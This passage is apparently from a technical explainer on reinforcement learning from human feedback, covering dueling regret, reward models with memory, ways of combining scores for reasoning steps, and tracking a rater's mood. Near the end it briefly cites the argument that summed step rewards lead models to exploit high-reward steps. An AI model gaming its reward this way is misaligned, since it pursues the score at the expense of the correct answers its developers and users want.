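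The results are compatible because they rely on different properties of a problem. The first result requires that a limited amount of data can cover the available behaviour, but it barely restricts the form of the reward. The two-step problems have too much behaviour to cover. Learning from each step's reward is still easy because that reward has a simple form. The total of the two rewards does not, and learning from it is as hard as searching for a small region where a ReLU neuron gives a non-zero output.

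In the five-digit combination lock, the hidden state is whether the digits so far are right. If the situation is defined as the history, coverability is 1,024, because each combination leads to a different history. If a light showed the hidden state, the situation could be defined as the step number and the light, and coverability would be at most 8, for two states of the light and four options. One click at the end would then be enough for efficient learning. Clicks after every digit are so valuable in the original lock because they give the information that the light would.

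A developer can also estimate scores for the steps without asking anyone to judge them, by letting the model complete a partial answer many times and recording how often the result is good. Jia and colleagues prove that the right score for a step is its advantage, which is the success rate after the step minus the average success rate before it. Using the success rate itself as the score can favour the wrong answer.

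For example, suppose opening X leads to success 60% of the time whatever the model does next, while opening Y leads to success only if the model then chooses the right one of ten continuations. A model that chooses at random succeeds 60% of the time after X and 10% after Y. If each step is scored by the success rate after it, X followed by any continuation scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, while Y followed by the right continuation scores 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. A model that maximizes this score would choose X, although Y can succeed every time. Scoring each step by its advantage, the change in success rate, puts Y first. The average success rate before the opening is 35%, so X scores 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 and Y followed by the right continuation scores −0.25 + 0.9 = 0.65.

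Evaluating a partial answer by sampling completions works well for maths problems because a program can check thousands of them. If the outcome is a reader's satisfaction, someone has to rate each completion, and the rater has to be in the state that the partial answer would have produced.

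## Why do comparisons need a different learning algorithm?

An agent that learns from ratings looks for the policy with the highest ratings. With comparisons, the agent controls both answers, so it can make one answer win decisively by making the other bad. A ratings algorithm therefore needs changes before it can learn from comparisons.

### Counting both answers

Because the user reads both answers, dueling regret counts the average shortfall of the two policies, π₁ and π₂, that the agent runs in each round:

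Regret_D(T) = Σ_t [V(best policy) − (V(π₁) + V(π₂))/2]

Suppose an assistant has three policies, and each always writes the same answer. A's answer is worth 1.0, B's is worth 0.9 and C's is worth 0. Showing answers from A and B gives a regret of 0.05 in that round, and showing answers from A and C gives a regret of 0.5. The regret is zero only if both answers come from A.

Like ordinary regret, this measure suits a deployed assistant that learns from its own users. With paid raters, the number of comparisons matters more.

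Kausik and colleagues point out that a developer can also compare every new policy with a fixed baseline and treat the results as ratings. The baseline's value never changes, so the policy that beats it by the most is the best policy. But half of what users read then comes from the baseline. The assistant loses at least 0.05 per round if the baseline is B, and at least 0.5 if it is C, for as long as the comparisons continue.

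### Why the obvious method fails

To avoid a fixed baseline, we could treat the pair (π₁, π₂) as one large policy, treat the comparison as its rating, and run any ratings algorithm. The reward of a pair is then the difference in value between its two policies:

| Answers shown | Difference in value | Dueling regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| B and C | 0.9 | 0.55 |
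| A and C | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| C and C | 0 | 1.0 |

A ratings algorithm looks for the largest difference, so it settles on A and C and loses 0.5 per round for ever.

Kausik and colleagues prove that this always happens unless all policies are equally good. Let V_max and V_min be the values of the best and worst policies. The best pair has a difference of V_max − V_min, so the ratings algorithm's own regret is

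Σ_t [(V_max − V_min) − (V(π₁) − V(π₂))] = Σ_t [V_max − V(π₁)] + Σ_t [V(π₂) − V_min]

Neither sum on the right can be negative. If the algorithm works, its regret grows more slowly than T, so both sums must too. On average, π₁ therefore approaches the best policy and π₂ the worst, and a better ratings algorithm only settles on this bad pair sooner. The dueling regret grows as T × (V_max − V_min)/2, which is 500 after 1,000 rounds in the example.

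Two simple fixes also fail. An agent that looks for the smallest difference can't tell the pair A and A from the pair C and C. An agent that always shows its current favourite twice gets answers no better than coin flips, so it never finds out whether its favourite is wrong.

### A method that works

The solution of Kausik and colleagues uses the confidence set of an optimistic ratings algorithm such as POR-UCRL. In each round, the agent does the following:

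1. It keeps as candidates all policies that are the best under at least one plausible model.
2. It runs the two candidates whose difference in value varies most across the plausible models.
3. It fits the difference f(τ₁) − f(τ₂) to all the comparisons so far and removes the models that are too far from the best fit.

Suppose three models of the assistant's policies are plausible at the start:

| Model | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Best policy |
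|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | B |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | C |

All three policies are candidates. A's lead over C ranges from −0.6 to 1.0, a spread of 1.6. The spread is 1.5 for B and C, and 0.5 for A and B. The agent shows A and C because their spread is the largest. The obvious method would also choose this pair, but here the agent stops choosing it once it knows that C is worse.

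With a logistic link, A beats C 73% of the time under model 1, 65% under model 2 and 35% under model 3. Suppose model 1 remains the best fit and the threshold β is 1, as in the earlier example with ratings. After eight comparisons, the squared differences between the predictions of models 1 and 3 add up to 8 × 0.377² = 1.14, which exceeds β, so the agent removes model 3. C is not the best option under any remaining model, so the agent stops showing it.

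The agent now compares A with B. Model 1 predicts that A wins 52% of the time and model 2 predicts 40%. Because these predictions are closer together, the agent needs 62 more comparisons to rule out model 2, but each adds only 0.05 to the regret. After that, A is the only candidate and the regret stops growing. The total regret is 8 × 0.5 + 62 × 0.05 = 7.1. If the obvious method used its preferred pair throughout, its regret would reach 35 over the same 70 rounds and keep growing.

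The general proof assumes that the true model is in the confidence set, which is very likely. Let π be either of the two policies that the agent runs. Some plausible model makes π the best, so under that model the truly best policy has no lead over π. Its true lead is therefore at most the spread of that lead across the plausible models. The truly best policy is also a candidate, so the agent could have paired it with π. It chose another pair only if that pair's spread was at least as large. The regret in each round is therefore at most the spread for the pair that the user compares, and the user's answers help reduce that spread.

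Kausik and colleagues give a second version for algorithms that use bonuses, such as POR-UCBVI. This version keeps every policy that no other policy beats by more than the bonus for that pair, and runs the pair with the largest bonus.

Both versions are harder to compute than the ratings algorithms they are based on, because the agent has to find all the policies that might be best, including those that use the history, and then search over pairs of them.

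### How much harder is it to learn from comparisons?

The dueling regret of the confidence-set method has one term for learning the transitions and one for learning the difference function. The first term has the same order as with ratings. The second term depends on the eluder dimension of the class of differences, which could be much larger than that of F, the class of reward functions.

Kausik and colleagues state a lemma that the eluder dimension of the differences at tolerance ε is at most nine times that of F at tolerance ε/2. The dimension appears under a square root in the reward term, so that term would grow by a factor of at most about three. They conclude that the dueling regret has the same order as POR-UCRL's regret with ratings, so it also grows as √T.

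The proof of the lemma has a mistake, however. Suppose two candidate reward functions differ by a on the first trajectory and by b on the second, so that they differ by a − b on the comparison. The proof assumes that a and b must both be small if a − b is small, but a and b could both be 5. Such a shared difference is the additive constant that can't be determined from comparisons.

A counterexample shows that the lemma itself is false for some classes. Take 100 answers and 100 candidate reward functions. Candidate i gives every answer a score of i, plus 0.1 for answer i. One exact score identifies the candidate, and the eluder dimension is at most 2. In a comparison, the base score i cancels out, so the agent has to search for the answer with the extra 0.1. The eluder dimension of the differences is at least 98, far more than the lemma's bound of 9 × 2 = 18.

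The lemma's conclusion holds when the reward is linear in d known features. The difference between two such rewards is linear in the difference between the features, with the same d weights, so both dimensions are about d and comparisons match ratings in order of growth. For other classes, the general theorem still holds, but the developer has to work out the dimension of the differences directly.

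*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) treats the unknown constant more carefully by adding it explicitly to the reward class. A linear class with d weights then behaves like one with d + 1. For a general class with eluder dimension d_E, the paper's bound on the new dimension is of order H × d_E^(3/2)/ε, where ε is the tolerance. If ε is 1/√T, a regret bound that would otherwise grow as √T could grow as T^(3/4).

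Comparisons also make the guarantee about 18 times weaker for rewards between −3 and 3, because the constant factor for inverting the link rises from about 22 to about 405. This is a worst case. Once the agent has narrowed its candidates to good policies, it will often compare answers of similar value, where the link is steepest and the factor is smaller.

### Earlier methods

The idea of running the most uncertain pair of candidates comes from *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021). It uses the same kind of score as Chatterji and colleagues, with known features of the whole trajectory and unknown weights, but fits the weights to comparisons. The agent keeps every policy that no other policy clearly beats. It then runs the two whose average features differ most in directions it has explored least. If all policies have the same average value for some feature, the agent can't learn its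 weight from their differences, but it doesn't need that weight to choose between them.

When the transitions are known, their regret grows roughly as κd√T, where κ is the link-inversion factor from the previous sections. They note that d√T growth is nearly the best possible. Unknown transitions add terms of order H²√(SAdT) and H^(3/2) × S√(AdT). For 10 situations, 4 actions, 5 steps and 10 features, these terms total about 1,200 × √T, compared with 45 × √T for the transition term of Kausik and colleagues, with constants omitted from both. The newer method also allows feedback during the episode and other kinds of reward function.

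Wang, Liu and Jin instead compare trajectories with one fixed trajectory, τ₀, which the agent produces at the start by acting at random. They place an interface between the people and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. When the algorithm queries the reward of a trajectory τ, the interface checks whether all plausible reward functions give nearly the same value for r(τ) − r(τ₀). If they do, it returns that value without new comparisons. Otherwise, people compare τ with τ₀ many times, and the interface converts the win rate into a reward.

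The algorithm needs no more episodes than it would with numerical rewards, provided it tolerates small errors in those rewards. The number of comparisons depends on how hard the reward is to learn, not on the number of episodes. This suits a developer who pays raters, but the algorithm isn't designed for low dueling regret, since one side of every comparison is a random trajectory.

The interface may require a very large number of comparisons of the same two trajectories. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number is d_E/(ε₀²α²), where ε₀ is the permitted error and α is the smallest slope of the link function. With d_E = 10, ε₀ = 0.1 and α = 0.2, it is 25,000. The calculation assumes the answers are independent. A single rater would remember the two trajectories and might be in the same mood for hundreds of comparisons, so the developer would need many raters, who may have different rewards.

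The other method, P-OMLE, avoids this repetition by comparing each new trajectory with τ₀ only once and fitting the reward directly to the comparisons. The number of comparisons it needs grows linearly with the eluder dimension of the reward class, rather than with its cube, but it also depends on how hard the transitions are to learn.

Later papers change other parts of the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) also allows rewards for whole trajectories, but its algorithm learns a policy from comparisons without first fitting a reward model. It bounds the number of samples needed to find a good policy and concludes that RLHF is "almost no harder than classic RL". *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) studies adversarial preferences, which need not follow a fixed pattern. But these preferences are about individual situations rather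 than whole trajectories, so the model could represent a mood that builds up over an answer only if the situation included the history.

### When one hidden reward does not explain the comparisons

All the methods above except the last assume that each trajectory has a single hidden reward. A developer can test this with three answers. Suppose people prefer the first to the second 70% of the time and the second to the third 80% of the time. With a logistic link, the reward differences are about 0.85 and 1.39, which add up to about 2.23, so people should prefer the first answer to the third 90% of the time. If they prefer it only 80% of the time, the link function alone might be wrong. But no increasing link function could produce 30%, because the preferences would form a cycle.

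Passing this test doesn't prove that the link is right. Wang, Liu and Jin construct a second link function that gives the same three percentages with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3, instead of 0.85, 0 and −1.39. Suppose a policy produces the first answer 61% of the time and the third 39% of the time. (The printed proof swaps these two percentages.) Its average reward is −0.02 with the logistic link and +0.005 with the other. A policy that always gives the second answer, worth 0, is therefore better with the logistic link but worse with the other. So even if we knew exactly how often each answer wins, we couldn't tell from that alone which policy is best.

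Different users' votes can form a cycle when pooled, and so can one user's votes in different moods. Suppose a user is equally likely to be in any of three moods, and the same mood applies to both answers in a comparison:

| Mood | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Hurried | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Tired | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The user has a clear ranking in every mood. But across all three moods, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 59% of the time. This cycle can't occur with a deterministic decoder, because the text then determines the mood.

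The confidence-set method would not detect the problem. Suppose policy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If the agent has compared all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives the three policies equal rewards, so they all remain candidates however many comparisons the agent collects.

With uneven data, the agent can become confident and wrong. Suppose it starts with 100 comparisons of A with B, 100 of B with C and only 10 of A with C. The best fit ranks A above B and B above C, and predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, although the true figure is 30%. With a threshold of 1, no plausible model makes B or C the best. The agent therefore compares A with itself from then on and never finds out that most users would prefer C to A.

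If no single reward exists, the "best policy" in dueling regret is undefined. Wang, Liu and Jin instead look for the von Neumann winner, a possibly randomized policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. Such a policy always exists. In the 70% cycle, it chooses A, B and C with equal probability.

The von Neumann winner can differ from the policy with the highest average reward even when a single reward exists. For example, a policy whose answer is worth 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise has twice the average reward of one whose answer is always worth 1. But the second policy wins most comparisons between them, so it is the von Neumann winner. Wang, Liu and Jin note that the goals of finding the von Neumann winner and maximizing average reward agree if a hidden reward exists and the transitions are deterministic.

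The algorithm finds the von Neumann winner by having two learners compete. Each runs its own policy, a person compares the resulting trajectories, and each learner gets a reward only when its own trajectory wins. The obvious method that failed also compared two policies, but a single learner controlled both and gained by making one of them lose. Here the second learner is also rewarded only for winning, so it gains nothing by producing a bad trajectory.

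If people judge only the final situation, such as how clean a robot has left a kitchen, the competition works with existing algorithms. Each learner needs one that handles rewards that change from episode to episode, because its opponent keeps improving. But a person's internal state usually depends on more than the final situation. Wang, Liu and Jin give a method that allows preferences over whole trajectories, but the developer has to supply a class of functions that includes the one giving the true win rate for every pair of trajectories.

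## Can a reward model recover the hidden state from people's labels?

The algorithms with regret guarantees require the developer to supply a class of candidate reward functions. In practice, developers usually fit a neural network to people's labels instead. A network with memory can learn a summary of the past, which may serve as the internal state. Two papers from 2022 and 2023 introduced such networks, one for scores and one for comparisons.

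### A network that carries a state forward

Early and colleagues assume that a person's score for a whole trajectory comes from two functions:

u_{h+1} = δ(u_h, s_h, a_h)

G(τ) = Σ_h r(s_h, a_h, u_{h+1})

The function δ updates the internal state at each step, and the state always starts from the same value. This is a deterministic decoder in which the past affects the new state only through the old one. The reward machine for the user who never calms down has this structure.

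The labels are scores for complete trajectories, and nobody scores the steps. Training looks for the δ, r and starting state that minimise the squared error in the total:

Σ_i (G(τ_i) − predicted total for τ_i)²

Early and colleagues point out that this is multiple instance learning, in which each label applies to a group of items rather than a single item.

The running example shows why memory helps. Answer A, with its confusing step first, is worth 0.5 to the frustrated user, and answer B, with its confusing step last, is worth 2. If a network has no memory and its only input is whether each step is clear or confusing, it predicts the same total for both answers. Its best prediction is 1.25, which is off by 0.75 for each answer. A network that stores one number between steps can predict both totals correctly.

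Early and colleagues compared four designs. Three use a long short-term memory (LSTM), a network that carries a list of numbers from step to step. Learned gates control how much of the old list it keeps and how much new information it adds.

- The memoryless network predicts a reward from each step alone and adds up the rewards.
- The final-state network reads the whole trajectory and predicts the total from its last memory. To get the reward for one step, it predicts the total with and without that step and subtracts.
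- The step-reward network predicts a reward from its memory at every step and adds up the rewards.
- The shortcut network does the same, but also feeds the current step directly into the reward prediction, so the memory only has to hold what came before.

After training, the network sits between the environment and the agent. At each step it updates its memory, computes a reward, and passes both the memory and the reward to the agent. The reward is Markovian when the agent's state includes this memory, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm works. The agent needs the memory as well as the reward, because an agent without memory can fail even when its reward is correct.

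### Five tasks with a known hidden state

In four of the five test tasks, the agent moves around a square for 100 steps and sees only its own position. It earns rewards in a treasure zone, but the size of the reward depends on something it can't see. In the fifth task, a modified Lunar Lander game, the agent has to stay on a landing pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover.

A program calculated every label from the true reward function. For each navigation task, Early and colleagues generated 5,000 trajectories of random moves and filtered them to give a variety of outcomes. They limited the memory to two numbers because they knew two were enough. A developer modelling a real person would not know how many numbers the memory needed.

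The table shows the mean squared error in the predicted totals. The navigation results are averages over ten repeats:

| Task | What the agent can't see | Memoryless | Final-state | Step-reward | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | whether the treasure has switched from −1 to +1 | 130.8 | 3.15 | 7.31 | 0.61 |
| Moving | where the treasure zone is now | 22.2 | 13.0 | 11.1 | 5.31 |
| Key | whether it has collected the key | 7.76 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
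| Charger | how much charge it has built up | 7.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Lunar Lander | how long it has spent on the pad | 2.30 | 0.42 | 1.22 | 0.50 |

Every design with a memory beat the memoryless network on every task. On the Key task, the shortcut network reduced the typical error from about 2.8 points to 0.6. The Lunar Lander figures use a different scale and cover only the best five of ten training runs, because many of the others got stuck at a poor solution. Early and colleagues chose the five runs with the lowest errors on step rewards, which a developer with only human scores couldn't measure.

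The errors in the step rewards are less encouraging:

| Task | Memoryless | Final-state | Step-reward | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 0.217 | 101.8 | 0.263 | 0.073 |
| Moving | 0.068 | 3.033 | 0.069 | 0.026 |
| Key | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Charger | 0.025 | 0.037 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Lunar Lander (× 10⁻⁵) | 7.48 | 120.2 | 9.34 | 7.37 |

On Timer, the final-state network predicted totals about 40 times better than the memoryless network, but its step rewards were about 470 times worse. Its step rewards always add up to its predicted total, so they can be very wrong without affecting the fit. The step-reward network also predicted Timer totals far better than the memoryless network, but its step rewards were slightly worse than the memoryless network's. A good fit to people's scores is therefore weak evidence that a model has found the right reward for each step.

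The shortcut network produced the best agents. They came closest to matching agents given the true rewards and the true hidden state, and did better than those agents on Timer and Lunar Lander. On Lunar Lander, they were the only agents trained on learned rewards that reliably learned to hover. Early and colleagues suggest that the learned state may be easier for an agent to use than the true one, and that some errors in the reward may help by guiding the agent towards the goal. Agents given the true rewards without the hidden state did poorly.

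To test the effect of wrong labels, Early and colleagues randomly swapped scores between trajectories in the navigation tasks. In every case except the step rewards on Timer, at least 30% of the labels had to be wrong before the shortcut network did as badly as the memoryless network with perfect labels. But a rater's bad mood lowers many scores in a row, which random swaps don't reproduce, so the test provides little evidence about moods that come from outside the trajectory.

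Real labels would also contain less information. Early and colleagues acknowledge that people find it easier to rank trajectories than to give exact totals and can label only a small share of the data.

### Learning from people's comparisons

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used comparisons made by people. Their model gives each trajectory a score and applies the logistic link to the difference:

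P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(W(τ₁) − W(τ₂)), where W(τ) = Σ_h w_h(τ) × r_h(τ[h])

The reward r_h depends on the history up to step h, while the importance weight w_h depends on the whole trajectory, including later steps. The weights add up to 1, so W is a weighted average of the rewards.

The two users from the running example correspond to different parts of this formula. One user's frustration lowers the rewards for later steps, so r_h can represent it. Weights concentrated on the worst step and the last can represent the user who averages those two steps, with no change in the rewards.

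A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, calculates both parts. At each step it combines relevant information from a window of earlier steps, instead of carrying a single state forward as an LSTM does. The developer therefore has no short list of numbers to read as the person's state.

The tests used 12 existing datasets of simulated robot behaviour. Kim and colleagues compared short stretches of behaviour themselves, making between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per dataset. They fitted three reward models to these comparisons and trained agents on each, with eight runs per dataset. The table gives average scores under the benchmark's own reward, and average success rates for object handling:

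| Tasks | Benchmark's own reward | Memoryless model | LSTM model | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking a four-legged robot through a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Picking up and moving objects | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

Preference Transformer scored highest of the three learned models on nine of the 12 datasets. Its advantage was largest in the mazes, where Kim and colleagues also preferred its agents' behaviour in blind comparisons. The importance weights rose sharply at events such as a turn towards the goal or the robot flipping over.

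The LSTM model, based on the design of Early and colleagues, also has a memory, but it was only slightly better than the memoryless model in the mazes and worse at handling objects, so memory alone doesn't explain these results. Kim and colleagues also trained on choices made by a program that added up Markovian rewards. Preference Transformer still produced strong agents, so it can do well even when the labels don't reflect a changing internal state. The researchers suggest that it uses the history to give the agent more helpful rewards.

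The agent also receives the rewards r_h without the weights, so it doesn't maximise the score that predicts people's choices. With the right weights, the model can predict that the user who averages the worst step and the last prefers answer A to answer B. But if r_h is the value of each step, the unweighted rewards add up to 2 for both answers and don't favour A. Kim and colleagues leave using the weights to train agents to future work.

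Later research has extended the idea that a reward can belong to a group of steps. *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, which cites Early and colleagues, gives the example of a health app that makes several suggestions a day, all contributing to the goal of keeping the user active throughout a programme. Reward models for language models already read the whole answer, and much of the work on them has been about how to score the steps and combine the scores.

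### Combining scores for reasoning steps

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), models that score reasoning steps are usually trained on steps labelled correct, neutral or incorrect. These labels record whether a step is correct, which doesn't necessarily show whether the solution is on the right path. One internal state suggested by Kausik and colleagues, a reader's confidence that an answer is heading somewhere useful, is closer to a judgement of the path than of a step's correctness.

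Kausik and colleagues say process supervision fits their model, where the internal state represents the person's implicit intentions. They cite an anonymous 2024 manuscript on process-supervised RLHF for multi-step reasoning as an example of training a policy under their model with a learned reward.

In a broadly similar experiment, Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) trained two reward models for *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* using PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels for individual solution steps. One model scored each step, and the other judged whether a solution contained any mistake.

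Pan and colleagues then used each reward model to train a small language model with 1.3 billion parameters on maths problems. They had to combine the step scores into a single reward at the end of the answer, and they tried four rules: the average, the product, the highest score and the lowest score.

Each rule assumes something about what a judge remembers from earlier steps. Under the lowest-score rule, for instance, the judge needs to remember only the worst step so far. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the highest-score rule gave the best result, a relative improvement of 33%, while the average and the lowest score didn't help. On MATH, a harder set, all four rules reduced accuracy, and the model that judged whole solutions improved it by about 18%.

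These relative gains may come from only a few questions. When Pan and colleagues trained on MATH problems alone, accuracy on the MATH test was 2.6%, or 13 of about 500 questions. The step labels also record whether each step is correct, not how a reader reacted to it, so the experiment compares ways of combining judgements but doesn't test whether a reader's mood changes.

*Stop Summation* (2025) favours scoring a solution by its lowest step score instead of the usual sum, arguing that a sum leads models to exploit steps with high rewards. For example, if a correct step is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, a solution with ten correct steps and one mistake totals 9, while a correct three-step solution totals only 3. Their lowest scores are −1 and 1, so this rule ranks the correct solution first. The lowest score did poorly in Pan and colleagues' experiment, which shows that the best rule can depend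 on the model and the training method.

### What would count as recovering the state?

Even a perfect fit to the labels doesn't determine what the learned state means. A state that measures frustration from 0 to 1 predicts the same labels as one that measures calm from 1 to 0, if δ and r change to match. The learned state may also contain irrelevant information. On the Key task, the shortcut network's memory separated trajectories with the key from those without it, but it also separated trajectories by the agent's horizontal position.

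Early and colleagues could interpret the memory because they knew the true state. They also tested it with hand-designed trajectories, including one in which the agent moved in and out of the charging zone and the memory changed accordingly. A developer could try the same with people by writing answers that should frustrate readers at known points. But they would also need to measure frustration separately, such as by asking the readers, to check what the memory represents.

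A more serious ambiguity is when the person gains or loses satisfaction. Suppose one user gets frustrated at a confusing step and then gains half a point instead of one from each later clear step. Another gains the full point from each later clear step, but at the end subtracts half a point for each of them. Their totals match for every answer, including 0.5 for answer A, so no number of whole-answer scores can distinguish them. Ratings of each half can, because the first user gives the halves of A −0.5 and 1, while the second gives them 0 and 0.5.

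In general, we can change the step rewards to

r′_h = r_h + Φ_{h+1} − Φ_h

where Φ is any function of the history that is 0 before the first step and after the last. The added terms cancel in the total, so r and r′ fit whole-trajectory scores equally well.

This ambiguity doesn't matter if the agent only has to maximise the undiscounted total, because every policy has the same value under both rewards. That is why Jia and colleagues could show that totals are sometimes enough to learn a good policy. But many agents discount later rewards. Early and colleagues' agents discounted rewards by 1% per step, so a reward moved 50 steps later kept about 61% of its weight. The ambiguity also matters to a developer who wants to find the step at which an answer lost the reader.

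It also affects how to treat biases. Early and colleagues describe a holiday planner that learns from star ratings. If customers follow the peak-end rule, the planner could spend most of the budget on one spectacular day and a good ending, or it could try to make every day enjoyable. Early and colleagues leave open which it should do, but argue that the reward model has to include the bias in either case. To remove the bias afterwards, the developer would need to know how much customers enjoyed each day, and ratings of the whole holiday don't determine that.

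A model with memory may fit people's labels better even if people don't have the hidden state it assumes. To check this, a developer could fit models with and without memory to artificial labels that don't depend on history. If the model with memory has the same advantage on these labels, its advantage on human labels is not evidence of a changing state. It would also help to measure how well each model predicts new human choices, since an agent's score depends on much else besides the reward model's accuracy.

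Finally, the memory may represent a missing feature of the environment rather than the judge's mood, because the equations of Early and colleagues fit either. In all five of their tasks, the hidden state is a fact about the environment, such as whether the agent has the key. The same is true of Kim and colleagues' most striking demonstration, in which a simulated one-legged robot learned to do double backflips from 300 comparisons. An agent with a memoryless reward model failed, because the reward has to depend on the number of rotations so far. If the situation included that number, the reward model would not need a memory.

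A developer could separate the two explanations by changing the person's condition without changing the trajectory. A short break halfway through an answer may calm a frustrated reader, but it can't change whether a robot has collected a key. If ratings of the second half rise after a break, part of the hidden state is probably in the reader, although a long break could also make them forget what they read.

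A person's mood may also carry over to their next, unrelated answer. Neither model can represent this, because the memory in Early and colleagues' model restarts from the same value for every trajectory, and Preference Transformer uses only a window of steps within a single trajectory. Detecting such a mood requires a model that tracks the same person across answers.

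## How is a state that persists across questions or conversation turns tracked?

A PORMDP can't carry a mood over from one answer to the next either, because the history is empty at the start of every episode. A developer could avoid this by treating a whole session as one episode, but a serious drawback is that a rater who reads 50 answers of four steps each would then produce one 200-step episode instead of 50 four-step episodes. Policies in a PORMDP also don't use feedback from earlier in the same episode, although a run of low ratings is good evidence of a bad mood.

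The alternative is to carry a belief about the person from one question to the next. This requires a POMDP, in which replies as well as ratings can depend on the hidden state.

### Updating a belief about a user's mood

Suppose a user is either content or frustrated, and the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that they are content. From one turn to the next, the user's mood stays the same with probability 0.8. Before the next reply arrives, the chance that the user is content is

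0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

The first term covers users who were content and stay so, and the second covers frustrated users who recover.

The reply turns out to be curt. Content users write curt replies 20% of the time and frustrated users 60% of the time, so by Bayes' rule the chance that this user is content is now

(0.62 × 0.2) / (0.62 × 0.2 + 0.38 × 0.6) = 0.124 / 0.352 = 0.35

The assistant repeats the two calculations at every turn. If the next reply is also curt, the chance falls to 0.19; otherwise it rises to 0.58.

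If the user sends no more replies, the belief drifts back towards 0.5, because moods change. It goes from 0.35 to 0.41 after one turn and 0.49 after five, so an old curt reply soon becomes very weak evidence of the current mood. If the hidden state never changed, the reply would remain just as informative. The longer the state persists, the more of the past the assistant needs to consider.

Ratings are also evidence about mood, but often weak. In the running example, a content user gives a clear step a thumbs down 27% of the time and a frustrated user 38% of the time. After the first curt reply, a thumbs down on a clear step in the same turn would lower the probability that the user is content only from 0.35 to 0.28.

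This calculation also assumes that the assistant already knows how much each kind of user values a clear step. In practice, the developer has to estimate the rewards and the moods together, because inferring either one requires the other.

### Learning moods from linked questions

*Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, 2019) models how a person's mood changes what they want from a self-driving car. A person stuck behind a slow driver may become impatient and care more about speed and less about keeping a safe distance. The model has a reward function for each mood and rules for moving between moods.

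A list of numbers φ(ξ) describes a short clip of driving ξ. In mood j, the clip's reward is w_j·φ(ξ), and the person chooses between two clips according to the logistic curve. A second set of weights, β_j, describes which events bring on mood j:

P(next mood is j, given current mood i and clip ξ) ∝ G_ij × exp(β_j·φ(ξ))

The designer chooses G_ij, the person's general tendency to move from mood i to mood j. For example, G can rule out a direct jump from defensive to aggressive.

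When comparisons are separate, changes in a person's mood look like noise in their answers. For example, a person may prefer to slow down when another car cuts in, and then, out of frustration, prefer to block the next car that tries it. Basu and colleagues therefore link their questions into a hierarchical query. The person first watches a clip that sets their mood, then compares two continuations of that clip, and finally compares two continuations of the one they preferred.

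Suppose overtaking beats waiting by 2 points for a rushed person and loses by 1 point for a calm one. The person is rushed with probability 0.73 after a clip in which another car cuts in, and with probability 0.27 after a clip of polite traffic. They then choose overtaking 72% of the time after the first clip and 43% after the second. The comparison is the same both times, so the difference must come from the earlier clip. The links let a model represent this difference, whereas a model with one fixed reward function would predict the average of the two percentages both times.

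The program keeps a probability distribution over all the weights. It updates this distribution by adding up the probabilities of every sequence of moods that could have produced the answers, without ever identifying which mood the person was in.

The program also chooses which questions to ask. A query with two comparisons has four possible pairs of answers. For each query in a database of 10,000, the program averages the probability of each pair over a sample of plausible weights, then sums the squares of the four averages. It asks the query with the lowest sum. The sum is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 if all four pairs are equally likely, and 0.52 if their probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The rule therefore favours questions with unpredictable answers, which are usually informative. However, a query that compares identical clips would also score 0.25, and its answers would give the program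 no information.

Basu and colleagues' general model allows a mood to last across many queries, but the version they tested doesn't. Their experiments used two moods and set every G_ij to 1/2, so the next mood depends only on the last clip. After the same clip, a person who was already angry is no more likely to be angry than one who was calm. In the content-or-frustrated example, this corresponds to a persistence of 0.5, where the assistant can't learn anything about the current mood from earlier replies. Each query also begins with a new clip to reset the mood.

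In simulations with five driving features, such as speed and distance to other cars, the estimated weights moved close to the true ones, even when the simulated users made noisy choices. Choosing the queries sped up learning for one of the two moods. The weights that govern mood changes took longest to learn.

The test with people was less successful. Basu and colleagues first learned a general model from 50 hierarchical queries, then adapted it to each of ten participants. The participants rated clips on a seven-point scale for how much they would like to ride in the car. They rated driving that was optimal for the two learned reward functions above altered and random versions. But each person's two functions were nearly the same, with average rewards only 6% to 12% apart, and the ratings did not depend significantly on mood. Basu and colleagues suggest that legal driving leaves little room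 for different preferences, and that their simulator may not have made anyone angry.

### Do earlier items affect a rater's answers?

In the driving study, people reacted to events within one scene. In most datasets, a rater judges a series of unrelated items, but psychologists have long known that earlier items can still affect how later ones are rated. According to Mozer, Pashler and colleagues (2010), in *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies*, people can't rate things on an absolute scale and rely on reference points from recent experience.

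A rating can move towards the previous one, which is called assimilation, or away from it, which is called contrast. In a 1968 experiment that showed contrast, people judged poisoning a neighbour's barking dog to be more evil just after judging the theft of a hotel towel than just after judging the use of guns on striking workers.

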